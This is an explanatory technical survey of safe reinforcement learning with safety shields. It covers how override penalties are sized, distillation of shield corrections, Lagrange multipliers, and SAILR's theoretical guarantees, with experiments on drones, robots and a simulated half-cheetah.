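Swapping the actions would corrupt both stores. The policy's store would attach the penalty to the safe action, as in the tank example. If the model's store recorded 0.9, the model would learn that 0.9 moves the system the way 0.2 does. That error could still matter after the shield changes, because a later shield might allow 0.9.

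The penalized records are valid only for the shield that produced them. Dyna-SAuR keeps the shield fixed while it trains the policy, then deletes the policy's stored records and retrains from scratch in the next cycle. The dynamics model can keep its older data, because the effect of an executed action does not depend on the shield.

A weight of 1 is easier to defend here than in general because the method scales every action dimension to run from −1 to 1. The largest possible distance still grows with the number of dimensions. It is 2 in the paper's cart-and-pole task, which has one action dimension, and about 4.9 in its walking-robot task, which has six.

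Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods Eisele and colleagues compared it with. The main ablations remove parts of the shield's design but keep the penalty, so the result supports the whole system, with its shield on, rather than the distance penalty in particular.

### Training the policy on the corrections

A penalty reduces the shield's correction to a single number, so the learner needs many penalties to learn which action it should have proposed. Two methods from 2026 instead train the policy to output the corrected action.

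Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, do this for teams of robots that must avoid one another. Their shield corrects the whole team's actions together, which takes 16.9 milliseconds per step for 20 robots, compared with 0.6 milliseconds per robot for the learned policy. They therefore want to remove the shield after training, but they see two obstacles. Aliasing leads the critic to overrate unsafe proposals, and the shield keeps near-collisions out of the training data.

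To address the first obstacle, they use implicit Q-learning, an algorithm that learns only from executed actions. The policy imitates these actions, giving more weight to those with better results and to those the shield had corrected. To address the second, they generate artificial states in which robots are close to a collision. In each state, they apply the shield to the output of a simple goal-seeking controller and train the policy to copy the result. They call this distillation, and it doesn't require taking real or simulated steps in those dangerous states or differentiating the shield.

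The table shows results from tests with three robots and four obstacles, with the shield turned off. All five policies trained with the same shield. Soft actor-critic is a standard off-policy algorithm. CBF-RL adds an override penalty to its reward, along with a term that discourages robots from approaching safety limits.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Robots reaching their goal |
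|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 98.3% | 100.0% |
| CBF-RL | 44.0% | 11.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| Soft actor-critic with distillation | 0.0% | 95.4% |
| Implicit Q-learning with distillation | 0.0% | 93.4% |

The reward terms more than halved the collision rate, but most robots then failed to arrive. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute this to the term that penalizes approaching limits, since every route through a crowded crossing approaches one. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about the override penalty alone. The evidence for distillation is clearer, because adding it to either algorithm eliminated collisions in this setting. When the researchers ran the policies with 16 robots instead of three, implicit Q-learning collided in every episode without distillation and in 7 percent of episodes with it.

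*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* applies a similar idea to a policy that learns from demonstrations, without rewards. Training alternates one step toward the demonstrated actions with several safety steps toward the shield's corrections. The paper proves that adding the squared distance to the imitation loss with a weight λ instead leaves a gap between the policy's actions and the corrections whenever the demonstrations pull the policy past the safety limit.

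A one-dimensional case shows why. If the demonstrator chose 3 and the limit is 1, the policy minimizes

½(a − 3)² + ½λ(a − 1)²

and settles at (3 + λ) / (1 + λ). That is 2 for λ = 1, 1.2 for λ = 9 and 1.02 for λ = 99, always past the limit. A squared-distance override penalty does not have this problem if the critic is exact and the shield uses projection, because aliasing leaves no outward pull for the penalty to fight.

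The paper tested the weighted penalty and alternating steps on a simulated race car without its shield. Plain imitation broke the safety limits in 15.3 percent of episodes. The weighted penalty reduced this to 5.8 percent at its best weight, and alternating steps reduced it to 1.0 percent without slowing the laps. The rate for alternating steps rose to 6.1 percent when the method computed the corrections once for the whole block of safety steps instead of recomputing them before every step.

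Much of the gain came through the training data. The policy's driving helped determine which states the expert labeled, so a safer policy collected better examples. Plain imitation retrained on data from an alternating run broke the limits in 13 of 360 episodes, compared with 110 of 360 when retrained on data from a plain run. Whether alternating steps would work as well in reward-based learning is an open question.

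The methods also differ in what they require from the shield:

| Training signal | Required from the shield |
|---|---|
| Constant penalty | Whether it blocked the proposal |
| Distance or squared-distance penalty | The executed action, with a meaningful distance to the proposal |
| Shield as the policy's last layer | The executed action and its derivative with respect to the proposal |
| Distillation | Corrections in artificial states that the system never visited |
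| Alternating safety steps | Corrections for the training states, preferably recomputed as the policy changes |

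## How large should the penalty be?

If a learner's value estimates are exact and it always takes its highest-rated action, a penalty of β = 0.01 works as well as β = 100. Real learners' estimates have errors, so β must be more than twice the largest error. Most real learners also keep some randomness in their choices, which can raise this minimum and, for on-policy learners, makes a very large β harmful.

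### The odds of proposing a blocked action

Many algorithms pick better actions more often without ruling out worse ones. For a list of actions, a common rule is

probability of a ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / τ )

The *temperature* τ sets how randomly the learner picks actions. When τ is near zero, the learner almost always picks the highest-rated action, and when τ is high, it picks all actions about equally often.

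If a blocked action a and its replacement a' lead to the same reward and next state, then Q(s, a) = Q(s, a') − β. Dividing one probability by the other gives the odds of the blocked action against its replacement:

exp( (Q(s, a') − β) / τ ) / exp( Q(s, a') / τ ) = exp(−β/τ)

The task rewards cancel, so only the ratio of β to τ matters. If these are the only two actions, the learner proposes the blocked one with probability 1 / (1 + exp(β/τ)). At τ = 0.2, this probability is 50 percent for β = 0, 49 percent for β = 0.01, 27 percent for β = 0.2 and 0.7 percent for β = 1.

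To get the probability down to a target p, the designer needs

β = τ · ln( (1 − p) / p )

At τ = 0.2, a target of one in a thousand requires β = 1.4, and one in a million requires 2.8. The required β grows so slowly that there is rarely a reason to make it hundreds of times larger than τ. Having more blocked actions raises it only slightly. With six blocked and four safe actions that are otherwise equally good, the learner proposes a blocked action 1 percent of the time at β = 1.

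A penalty that works at one temperature may fail at another. With β = 1, the odds are about 1 in 22,000 at τ = 0.1 but more than 1 in 3 at τ = 1. Soft actor-critic has such a temperature. Krasowski and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for their quadrotor but let the algorithm learn it for their pendulum. When the temperature is learned, the effect of a fixed β changes during training.

### What a large penalty costs

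No penalty can reduce the overrides that forced exploration causes. If 10 percent of moves are random and the shield blocks two of the four possible actions, overrides occur on at least 5 percent of steps, so a penalty of β = 100 lowers the average reward by at least 5 per step.

Now suppose the goal lies at the end of a six-step corridor with hazards on both sides, and a ten-step detour avoids the hazards. Every step earns −1. If we ignore discounting and the delays from random moves, the corridor is worth −6 and the detour −10, so the corridor is better. With β = 100, exploration lowers the corridor's value by 30, to −36. An on-policy learner will then take the detour, even though the shield makes the corridor safe.

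The preference flips when β passes about 13, because the penalties from random moves in the corridor, which total 0.3β, then exceed its advantage of 4. Reducing random moves to 1 percent also fixes the problem. At β = 100, this lowers the penalties to 3 and makes the corridor worth −9.

Q-learning avoids this problem because its update uses only the value of the best next action. In the corridor, the best action is to step forward, which carries no penalty, so the corridor's value stays at −6 however large β is. SARSA's values include its exploratory moves, so the average penalty passes back into the values of earlier states.

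Soft actor-critic is also off-policy, but unlike Q-learning, it averages over its own policy when it estimates the value of the next state, so the estimate includes some penalties. The effect is small because the learner proposes blocked actions less often as β grows. In the two-action case, the average penalty per step is β / (1 + exp(β/τ)). This never exceeds 0.28τ, or 0.056 at τ = 0.2, and it approaches zero for large β.

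Large penalties can also weaken the effect of the task reward during training. Many implementations of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular on-policy algorithm, divide each batch of learning signals by their standard deviation. If 5 percent of the steps in a batch carry a penalty of 100, the penalties alone produce a standard deviation of about 22. Dividing by that shrinks a difference of 1 in task return to less than 0.05, so the policy learns little about the task until the overrides become rare.

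### The drone study

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues varied the weight of an override penalty by a factor of 1,000. In their main experiment, a simulated Crazyflie had five seconds to fly a figure-eight. The policy set the thrust of each of the four rotors 50 times a second. The reward was

r = exp(−2 · distance²)

where the distance is between the drone and the point it should have reached. A perfect flight would earn 1 per step and 250 in total. The position limits were 5 percent tighter than the full extent of the path, however, so a drone could not follow the path exactly without violating them. There were also limits on speed, tilt and rotation.

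The shield looked 20 steps ahead and made the smallest correction that kept the drone safe. The researchers modified ordinary PPO by running the shield during training, starting each episode in a state from which the shield could keep the drone safe, and subtracting a penalty from the reward. The penalty was a weight, β, times the squared length of the correction, so β is not directly comparable to the task reward. A correction of length 0.1 reduces the reward by 0.001 when β is 0.1, and by 1 when β is 100.

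They first tested every combination of the three changes with β = 1. The penalty reduced violations during training, made the control smoother and raised the return. Using all three changes gave the highest return, the fastest learning and the fewest violations.

They then used all three changes with weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. For comparison, they trained policies with none of the changes and a fixed penalty of 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 for each step that violated a limit. Violation penalties above 1 kept the policy from converging. They trained every variant five times and tested it from 100 starting states. In the table, the rate of change measures how sharply the rotor commands change, so lower values mean smoother control.

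| Training | Return, shield on | Return, shield off | Rate of change, shield on | Training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, violation penalty 0 | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 | 82.8% |
| No shield, violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 10.0 | 78.0% |
| No shield, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 | 67.0% |
| No shield, violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 3.2 | 74.5% |
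| Shield, β = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 | 0.23% |
| Shield, β = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 | 0.22% |
| Shield, β = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 | 0.22% |
| Shield, β = 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 | 0.22% |

With the shield on, the penalty weight made little difference to the return. The best and worst weights gave returns about 5 percent apart, and the standard deviation of each result was about 14. The best override weight gave a return 2 percent higher than the best violation penalty.

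The penalty weight β affected smoothness and performance without the shield far more than it affected return with the shield. Raising β from 0.1 to 100 reduced the rate of change by two thirds. The policy trained at β = 1 had the highest return with the shield but was nearly useless without it. At β = 10, the return with the shield was less than 2 percent lower, and the policy did equally well on average without the shield, although those results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 50.

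A policy can earn a high return without the shield and still be unsafe. The policies trained without a shield earned more when the shield was off, probably because they could violate the limits to stay closer to the path. All of the policies violated limits in the shield-off test, though larger penalties of either kind reduced the number of violations. With the shield on, there were no violations during testing, and the few during training came from a setting that let the shield relax its limits slightly when it could not find a solution.

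The shielded policies also learned from less data. The fastest, with β = 10, reached 80 percent of its final return seven times sooner than the fastest unshielded policy, and it passed a return of 200 in a little over half as many steps. But each step took about five times as long to compute, so passing 200 took more computing time overall. In the test of separate changes, the researchers linked the largest gains in learning speed to the shield and the safe starting states, not to the penalty.

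For the real drone, they trained policies in a more detailed simulation with random variations and then made five flights with each. The drone had 15 seconds to fly a flat figure-eight twice, for a maximum return of 375. The policy chose tilt angles instead of rotor thrusts. These results are for flights with the shield on:

| Training | Return | Rate of change | Training steps with a violation |
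|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, violation penalty 0 | 263.5 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| No shield, violation penalty 1 | 311.7 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Shield, β = 0.1 | 314.2 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Shield, β = 1 | 316.1 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Shield, β = 10 | 305.5 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

A weight of 1 again gave the highest return, 20 percent above the policy trained with neither a shield nor a penalty. But the simple violation penalty achieved most of that gain and produced smoother control than any shielded policy. The override weight affected training violations more clearly here than in the first experiment. The shield was less reliable because the researchers allowed for typical errors in its model instead of the largest ones they measured. A larger penalty may have kept the policy away from situations where the shield could fail.

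The comparison between the two kinds of penalty is confounded because only the policies with override penalties were trained with the shield and safe starting states. The sweep also has no shielded policy with β = 0, so it gives good evidence about the effect of changing the weight but weaker evidence about whether a penalty helps at all.

### Weights in other papers

Other researchers have used very different weights, partly because their task rewards differ. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained a simulated agent to reach a goal among obstacles. Progress toward the goal earned up to 20 per step, while the penalty for a correction was

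100 · ( 1 − exp( −‖a − a'‖² / 0.5² ) )

The penalty is about 4 for a correction of 0.1 and 63 for a correction of 0.5, and it cannot exceed 100. This limit keeps a single extreme proposal from overwhelming the task reward. A second penalty depends on how far the proposal breaks the shield's safety condition. It has the same weight but no upper limit.

Yang and colleagues tested only this one weight. It worked well for their task, even though they used PPO. When they removed the shield after training, the policy still reached the goal in 92.7 percent of tests, compared with 38.7 percent for a policy trained with the shield but no penalty.

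*Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar penalty, with a maximum of 1, for humanoid robots that copy a reference motion while a shield keeps them away from obstacles. It adds two smaller penalties, with weights of 0.005 for proposals that break the safety condition and 0.015 for cases where the shield has to relax its limits. The researchers chose this design after comparing 29 configurations, with three training runs each, mainly by the rate of violations during training.

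To use the same penalties on a second motion-copying policy, they multiplied the weights by the ratio of the two policies' average returns instead of repeating the search. This keeps the penalties in proportion to the task reward with little computation, but it assumes that the average return is a good guide to how much individual actions matter.

Adding only the penalties to training behind the shield modestly reduced the time in violation, from 19.3 to 15.5 percent for the first policy and from 14.2 to 13.4 percent for the second, but it raised the average position error from 3.8 to 5.5 centimeters and from 12.6 to 13.6 centimeters. Giving the policies a description of the nearest obstacle constraint instead of penalties worked better on both measures, with violation times of 5.0 and 12.4 percent and errors of 3.5 and 12.5 centimeters. A larger penalty is therefore probably the wrong remedy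 if a policy has no information about why the shield steps in.

Markgraf and colleagues found no single penalty weight that was best across their tasks. On the pendulum, doubling the weight undid more than half of the on-policy algorithm's improvement. Krasowski and colleagues found that a constant penalty was enough to improve performance in their experiments, but they warn that other environments may need more careful tuning. In other work, constant penalties range from −1, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* assigns at an absorbing state, to −100, which Könighofer and colleagues used in Snake.

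The number of overrides matters as well as the size of each penalty, especially if the task gives a reward only at the end. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robot hands, has a human take over when the robot is about to fail. It penalizes the last few steps before each takeover, with the largest penalty on the final step, but caps the number of takeovers it penalizes per episode. The cap keeps the penalties from dominating the task reward. If success earns 1 and the penalties for each takeover total 0.2, ten takeovers would subtract 2 without a cap but only 0.6 with a cap of three. However, takeovers beyond the cap carry no penalty.

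### Adjusting the weight during training

Instead of choosing β directly, a designer can choose an acceptable override rate and let the training process find the weight. The usual tool is a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it for general safety costs: the policy maximizes its reward minus λ times the cost, and λ grows when the cost exceeds a set budget. For overrides, the update would be

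λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (override rate − d) )

where d is the target rate and η is the step size. In the two-action example, λ would settle at τ · ln( (1 − d) / d ). For a 1 percent target and τ = 0.2, this is 0.92. The designer doesn't need to know τ, because λ adjusts until the override rate matches the target.

The target override rate has to be achievable. If random moves alone cause overrides on 5 percent of steps, a target of 1 percent makes λ grow forever, and an on-policy learner will eventually avoid every narrow corridor. The designer can prevent this by measuring the override rate with exploration turned off.

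The multiplier can also overshoot. With a 1 percent target, an override rate of 50 percent raises λ by 0.49η per update, but a rate of zero lowers it by only 0.01η. Undoing one early increase can therefore take 49 updates.

Research on multipliers for safety violations has found similar instability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) used a multiplier as a baseline and tested several step sizes. In one set of results on its larger map, the average return fell from 0.607 at a step size of 0.01 to 0.405, 0.203 and finally zero as the step size rose to 0.15. These averages are consistent with three, two, one and none of the three training runs solving the task. The multiplier removed the need to tune the penalty size, but its step size needed tuning instead.

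*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also reports that such methods are sensitive to the multiplier's learning rate. It instead uses a safety term that stays between −1 and 0.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains one cause of the instability. For a fixed policy with average cost c and budget d, the best multiplier λ minimizes λ(d − c). This expression is linear in λ, so the best multiplier is zero if the cost is below the budget and as large as possible if it is above. A standard fix changes the multiplier gradually, but the multiplier still stays at zero until the cost exceeds the budget, and it can lag behind the policy if cost estimates arrive late. The paper's method lets the multiplier start rising earlier.

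*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses another method, borrowed from control engineering, that continuously estimates disturbances in the learning process and corrects the multiplier for them. According to the paper, large multipliers can destabilize the policy by forcing overly aggressive updates.

In theory, the multiplier could differ for each state and action, since some violations are worse than others. *EigenSafe* (2025) found that a single multiplier worked in practice because it grew large enough during training to enforce the safety constraint.

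These multipliers respond to safety costs or constraints, not to overrides. A working shield keeps violations close to zero no matter how often the policy proposes blocked actions, so a multiplier based on violations would fall to zero and the penalty would disappear. A multiplier based on overrides would avoid this, but none of these papers tests one.

In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) remove the penalty from the policy's reward. They argue that a small safety weight permits violations, a large one makes the policy too cautious, and a multiplier replaces manual tuning with an unstable optimization problem. Their policy trains with PPO behind a learned shield and receives only the task reward. In a simulated driving task, it had no violations and an average return of 19.2. When the policy trained without experiencing the shield's corrections, the average return was 9.0.

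This approach requires the shield to stay on, and someone must still choose a weight, because the learned shield has its own weight for balancing safety against small corrections. In a simple test with one moving object, cutting the maximum weight to a quarter reduced the share of safe runs from 100 percent to 0.01 percent. Doubling the original maximum kept every run safe and barely changed the return.

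### A procedure for choosing β

The evidence does not support a universal value, but it does support a way to search for one:

1. Train with the shield on and β = 0. Record the task return, the override rate and the typical size of a correction. If the shield will always stay on and the control is smooth enough, a penalty may be unnecessary.

2. Choose a starting value. For a constant penalty, use the larger of twice the estimated error in the learner's values and τ · ln( (1 − p) / p ), where p is an acceptable chance of proposing a blocked action. For a distance penalty, put all action dimensions on the same scale, then choose a weight that makes a typical correction cost about as much as a typical difference in reward between two actions. This second rule is only a rough guide.

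3. Train with the starting value, a tenth of it and ten times it, using at least five runs each. The drone results suggest that steps this large are fine enough for a first search. If neighboring values give very different results, as they did on Markgraf and colleagues' pendulum, try values between them.

4. Compare the policies by task return, with exploration turned off. If the shield will stay on, choose the highest return, and use smoothness to decide between close results. If the shield might fail or be unavailable, choose the smallest weight that gives acceptable results in a shield-off test. Don't choose by the fewest overrides alone, because a policy that does nothing may have none.

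5. If a larger β doesn't reduce overrides, look for another cause before raising it again. Random exploration may be producing them, or the policy may lack information that the shield uses. If the return falls instead, an on-policy learner may be avoiding useful states near the shield's limits, and less exploration may help more than a smaller β.

6. Adjust β whenever the task reward changes scale. Mohnot and colleagues' ratio of average returns provides a new starting value, which still needs testing.

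## When is the learned policy provably safe without the shield?

A shield that prevents every violation in training does not guarantee that the learned policy will be safe without it. Penalizing overrides can provide that guarantee in theory, but only if the learner comes very close to the best achievable score. The central theorem is about SAILR, the method Wagener, Boots and Cheng introduced in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*.

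### How SAILR trains

SAILR starts with a backup policy, μ, that is safe when run from the states in which episodes begin. The backup doesn't have to be good at the task; for a moving robot, it can simply brake.

The shield also needs an estimate of danger. Let D(s, a) be the probability of eventually becoming unsafe if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the backup, with later violations counting for less. D(s, μ) is the same quantity when the backup also chooses the first action. The shield overrides a when

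D(s, a) − D(s, μ) > η

where η is a threshold the designer sets. The left side is a safety version of what reinforcement learning calls an *advantage*.

Suppose η is 0.05. On a dry road, braking has a danger of 0.01 and accelerating has a danger of 0.20, so the shield blocks accelerating. On ice, braking has a danger of 0.90 and accelerating 0.92, so the shield allows both. A shield with a fixed limit of 0.05 would block both actions on ice and leave the learner with no allowed action. The relative rule always allows at least one action, provided the backup uses only actions that are also available to the learner.

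After an override, the backup takes control and brings the robot to safety, but the learner's data for that episode end at the blocked proposal. The learner is therefore solving the substitute problem described earlier, in which an override ends the episode with a reward R of zero or less. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize the return in this problem without constraints or multipliers. The designer may also use the new data to improve the danger estimate.

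### The two guarantees

The theorem assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1, that unsafe states are permanent and pay nothing, and that R = −1. Let ε be the learner's optimization error, meaning the gap between its return in the substitute problem and the best return anyone could get there. For the learned policy π and any comparison policy π*, both running without the shield,

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) · P(π*) + ε

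U(π) ≤ U(μ) + ε

V is the task return, P(π*) is the probability that the shield would override π* at some point, and U is the probability of becoming unsafe. So the learned policy gets almost as much task return as any policy the shield would rarely override, and it is almost as safe as the backup.

The second line is the simplest case, where the danger estimate is exact and η = 0. The general bound replaces U(μ) with the backup's estimated danger at the start and adds (σ + η)/(1 − γ), where σ measures how far the estimate falls short of being cautious enough.

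P and U are discounted, so an event at step t counts as γᵗ of an event. They also cover a whole run, which matters when putting numbers in. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If P(π*) is 1 percent, the first bound is

2/0.01 × 0.01 + ε = 2 + ε

or 2 percent of the maximum return plus the optimization error. Wagener and colleagues derive a slightly smaller factor, (2 − γ)/(1 − γ), before rounding it up. That factor is 101 here, which brings the loss down to 1.01 + ε.

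If each step independently has a 1 percent chance of an override, P(π*) is 0.01/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 percent. The bound is then 100.5, which is uninformative because no return can exceed 100. For P(π*) to be 1 percent, the shield can override only about one step in 10,000.

The first bound also covers the performance lost to an overcautious shield. If the best route runs through states where the shield intervenes, SAILR can't learn to take it. The loss can fall to zero when the comparison policy never becomes unsafe, η is zero, the backup is the safest possible policy and the estimate of its danger is exact, because a shield with these settings never overrides a perfectly safe policy.

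### Why the proof works

The return guarantee relies on a policy's return in the substitute problem never exceeding its true return. An override there subtracts a penalty of 1 and forfeits all future reward, which is at most 100, so a comparison policy with P(π*) = 1 percent loses at most 1.01. If its true return is 60, its return in the substitute problem is at least 58.99. A learner with ε = 0.5 gets at least 58.49 there, and its true return can't be lower, because continuing past a blocked action never yields less than zero reward.

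For the safety guarantee, imagine running the learned policy twice with the same luck, once with the shield and once without. The two runs are identical until the first blocked proposal. The unshielded run can therefore become unsafe only if the shielded run does too, or if the policy proposes a blocked action:

U(π) ≤ U(π with shield) + P(π)

It remains to show that P(π) is at most ε. Replacing each of a policy's blocked proposals with an allowed one removes the penalties and, since rewards are never negative, loses nothing elsewhere. The original policy therefore falls short of the optimum by at least P(π), and by definition this shortfall is at most ε.

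Both halves depend on rewards being non-negative. When rewards are negative, the agent can get a higher return by ending the episode, as described earlier.

The penalty |R| need not be 1. In general, the two bounds contain the terms (|R| + 1/(1 − γ)) · P(π*) and ε/|R|. The table uses γ = 0.99, P(π*) = 1 percent and ε = 0.5.

| Penalty size | Bound on lost return, before adding ε | Probability added to the safety bound |
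|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.001 | No useful bound |
| 1 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 10 | 1.10 | 5% |
| 100 | 2.00 | 0.5% |

If ε stays at 0.5, a penalty of 100 tightens the safety guarantee a hundredfold and adds less than 1 to the possible loss of return. But ε will probably change, because large penalties make the learner's estimates noisier and the problem harder to solve.

The swapping step also needs an allowed action in every state where the shield blocks something. Wagener and colleagues give a counterexample. One action earns nothing and leads to a safe state, while another earns 1 and leads to a state where the shield blocks everything. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of R = −1, the second action is worth 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the learner takes it, and without the shield it always ends up unsafe. A larger penalty fixes this example, but the required size grows with the number of steps before the learner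 reaches the state where everything is blocked. It is about 2.7 for a delay of 100 steps and about 152 for 500.

The same problem can arise if the backup uses an action the learner lacks, such as an external kill switch. The guarantee then also requires the assumption that the learner always has an acceptable action of its own. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds an emergency stop to the available actions. When no safe action remains, the method executes the stop and heavily penalizes the action that led there.

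### From theorem to usable number

For a neural network, ε is usually unknown because the best return in the substitute problem is unknown. The theorem also requires a very small ε. With R = −1, keeping the added danger to 1 percentage point requires ε ≤ 0.01, which is one ten-thousandth of the maximum return. A flat training curve is not evidence that the policy is that close to optimal.

Errors in the danger estimate have an even larger effect. If an estimate that would otherwise satisfy the theorem exactly is off by 0.001 everywhere, σ can be 0.00199. Dividing this by 1 − γ adds 20 percentage points of possible danger.

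Discounting also weakens the guarantee. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 459 counts as slightly less than 1 percent of an immediate one, so a policy that is certain to crash at that step would satisfy a 1 percent safety limit. For a controller that acts 50 times a second, step 459 comes about nine seconds into the run. If the backup itself is unsafe in 5 percent of runs, the theorem allows the learned policy to be unsafe just as often.

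In their proof, Wagener and colleagues first compare shielded and unshielded runs without discounting, for any number of steps. This comparison is more practical than the theorem because a designer can use it directly, by running the finished policy with the shield on and counting the runs that contain an override or a violation. With the same starting states and environment, the unshielded policy is no more likely to become unsafe than a shielded run is to contain one of these events. If 3,000 test runs contain neither, then with 95 percent confidence the chance of becoming unsafe without the shield is below 0.1 percent per run.

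This check doesn't require knowing ε, and it works however the policy was trained, with or without a penalty. But false alarms count against the policy, so a shield that blocks too often can make a policy that would be safe alone fail the check. Certifying very low failure rates also takes many runs. For example, it takes about 3 million clean runs to show that fewer than one in a million goes wrong.

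### If the episode continues after an override

Most of the penalties in the preceding sections subtract β and let the episode go on. A similar safety bound holds for them, by a short derivation that is not in the SAILR paper. Suppose the learner can propose whatever the shield would execute, and the shield would accept it. By the earlier substitution argument, a policy within ε of the optimum then has a discounted number of overrides of at most ε/β, and the probability of any override can't be larger than that. So

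U(π) ≤ U(π with shield) + ε/β

This version works with negative rewards too, so it avoids the trap in costly tasks.

It has no comparable guarantee about return. Suppose a policy can earn the full 100, but in half of its runs it opens with a blocked action that would crash the robot. With the shield on and β = 1, the policy loses only 0.5 on average, so its ε is 0.5. Without the shield, its return drops to about 50. In SAILR's substitute problem, an override ends the episode, so the policy also loses the reward that a crash would have destroyed. Its average loss there is 50.5, so it is clearly far from optimal.

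If rewards are non-negative and the shield will be removed, ending the episode gives the learner a stronger incentive to avoid overrides. If steps have negative rewards, subtracting a penalty and continuing the episode is safer, with the clean-run check afterwards.

### Experiments on a point robot and a half-cheetah

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated tasks, using PPO as the learning algorithm. In the first, a point-like robot earned reward for following a circle of radius 5 at high speed but had to stay within 2.5 of the center line, so it couldn't complete the circle. The second used the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that earned reward for forward speed and had to keep one of its links at a height between 0.4 and 1.

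The baselines were three methods that treat safety as a constraint: constrained policy optimization, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, and the same PPO method with a learned safety critic that filters actions. The researchers trained each method ten times on the point robot and eight times on the half-cheetah.

The point robot's backup policy braked to a stop. The researchers estimated danger in three ways: with neural networks, with an accurate model of the robot, and with a model with half the robot's true mass. Compared with the baselines, all three versions of SAILR had fewer violations during training, and had higher return and were safer with the shield off.

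On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer training violations than the baselines, and its return without the shield was comparable to that of constrained policy optimization. The researchers tried two kinds of shield. One used a planner that looked 16 steps ahead, with either an accurate or an inaccurate model, and the resulting policies were consistently safe without the shield. The other was a simple rule that predicted the link's height one step ahead and ended the episode if the height would leave a slightly narrowed range.

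The simple rule allowed no violations in training, which would have ranked it first among the shields on that measure alone, but its policies were consistently unsafe once the shield was removed. The likely reason is the dead-end problem. By the time a one-step prediction shows the link leaving its range, there may be no action left that would prevent it, so the learner collects reward on the way into states where every action it proposes is blocked.

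Results from varying the penalty on the half-cheetah support this explanation. With the planner, any nonzero penalty made the learner safe, as the theory predicts when an allowed action always exists. With the simple rule, only a relatively large penalty did. For both shields, larger penalties made the learner safe earlier in training and made the shield-off policy safer, but lowered that policy's return.

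The results also depended on how danger was estimated. In the main experiments, the researchers counted closeness to the unsafe region as partly dangerous, which made the shield more cautious. When they counted only actual violations on the point robot, only the version with the accurate model achieved high return and trained safely. When the model had the wrong mass, violations accumulated during training, and both return and safety got worse. More cautious danger estimates largely fixed these problems.

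These results support the method more than they confirm the theorem's bound, because the policies were much safer than the theorem guarantees. The neural-network shield used η = 0.08 and the planner used η = 0.2. Dividing by 1 − γ = 0.01 gives bounds of 8 and 20, and since a probability can't exceed 1, these guarantee nothing about safety in those runs. The rewards also fall outside the range the theorem assumes. The point robot's reward formula allows up to 10 per step, and negative values if the robot circles the wrong way.

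### Other routes to a guarantee

Some theorems use no shield and penalize failure itself. *Safe Value Functions* proves that in a deterministic system with bounded rewards, some finite penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure wherever possible, and that any larger penalty also works. The smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* derives a usable penalty by assuming that an unsafe action leads to failure within a known number of steps. For stochastic environments, *ROSARL* bases the penalty on how much the agent's actions affect what happens and how long the agent may take to reach an end state.

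All of these results concern exactly optimal policies, so they share SAILR's difficulty with ε and don't show how much danger a small error adds. For an exactly optimal policy, any negative R is enough in SAILR because the shield marks the fatal action itself, whereas a failure penalty has to outweigh all the reward the learner collects before the crash.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly offers guarantees narrower than safety without the shield. The guarantee in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* requires the same filter to stay on. Yang and colleagues prove that a safety condition designed for continuous time still holds approximately in a simulator that advances in small time steps, but only for a controller that satisfies the condition in every state. Their filter enforces the condition during training, but their penalty only encourages it, so the policy's success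 without the filter is an experimental result that the theorem does not guarantee. *HULK* (2026), which uses the same approach to train humanoid robots for forceful whole-body tasks, acknowledges that the policy does not inherit the filter's ideal guarantee once the filter is off.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) study the case where a person can press an emergency stop and the learner receives −1 for each stop but no task reward. They prove that if some policy can avoid every stop, then the policies with the fewest stops are exactly those that avoid both actions that trigger a stop and actions that lead to states where a stop is unavoidable. This describes full internalization precisely, but many of the policies that achieve it are useless. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor stopped the craft when it descended too fast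 near the ground. A learner trained with *RLIF* (2023), a method that relies on interventions alone, learned to stay away from the ground.

Their own method keeps the learner close to an earlier policy that encodes some knowledge of the task. They prove the exact solution never triggers more interventions than the earlier policy. Whether this solution is safe without the supervisor still depends on the supervisor having detected every danger.

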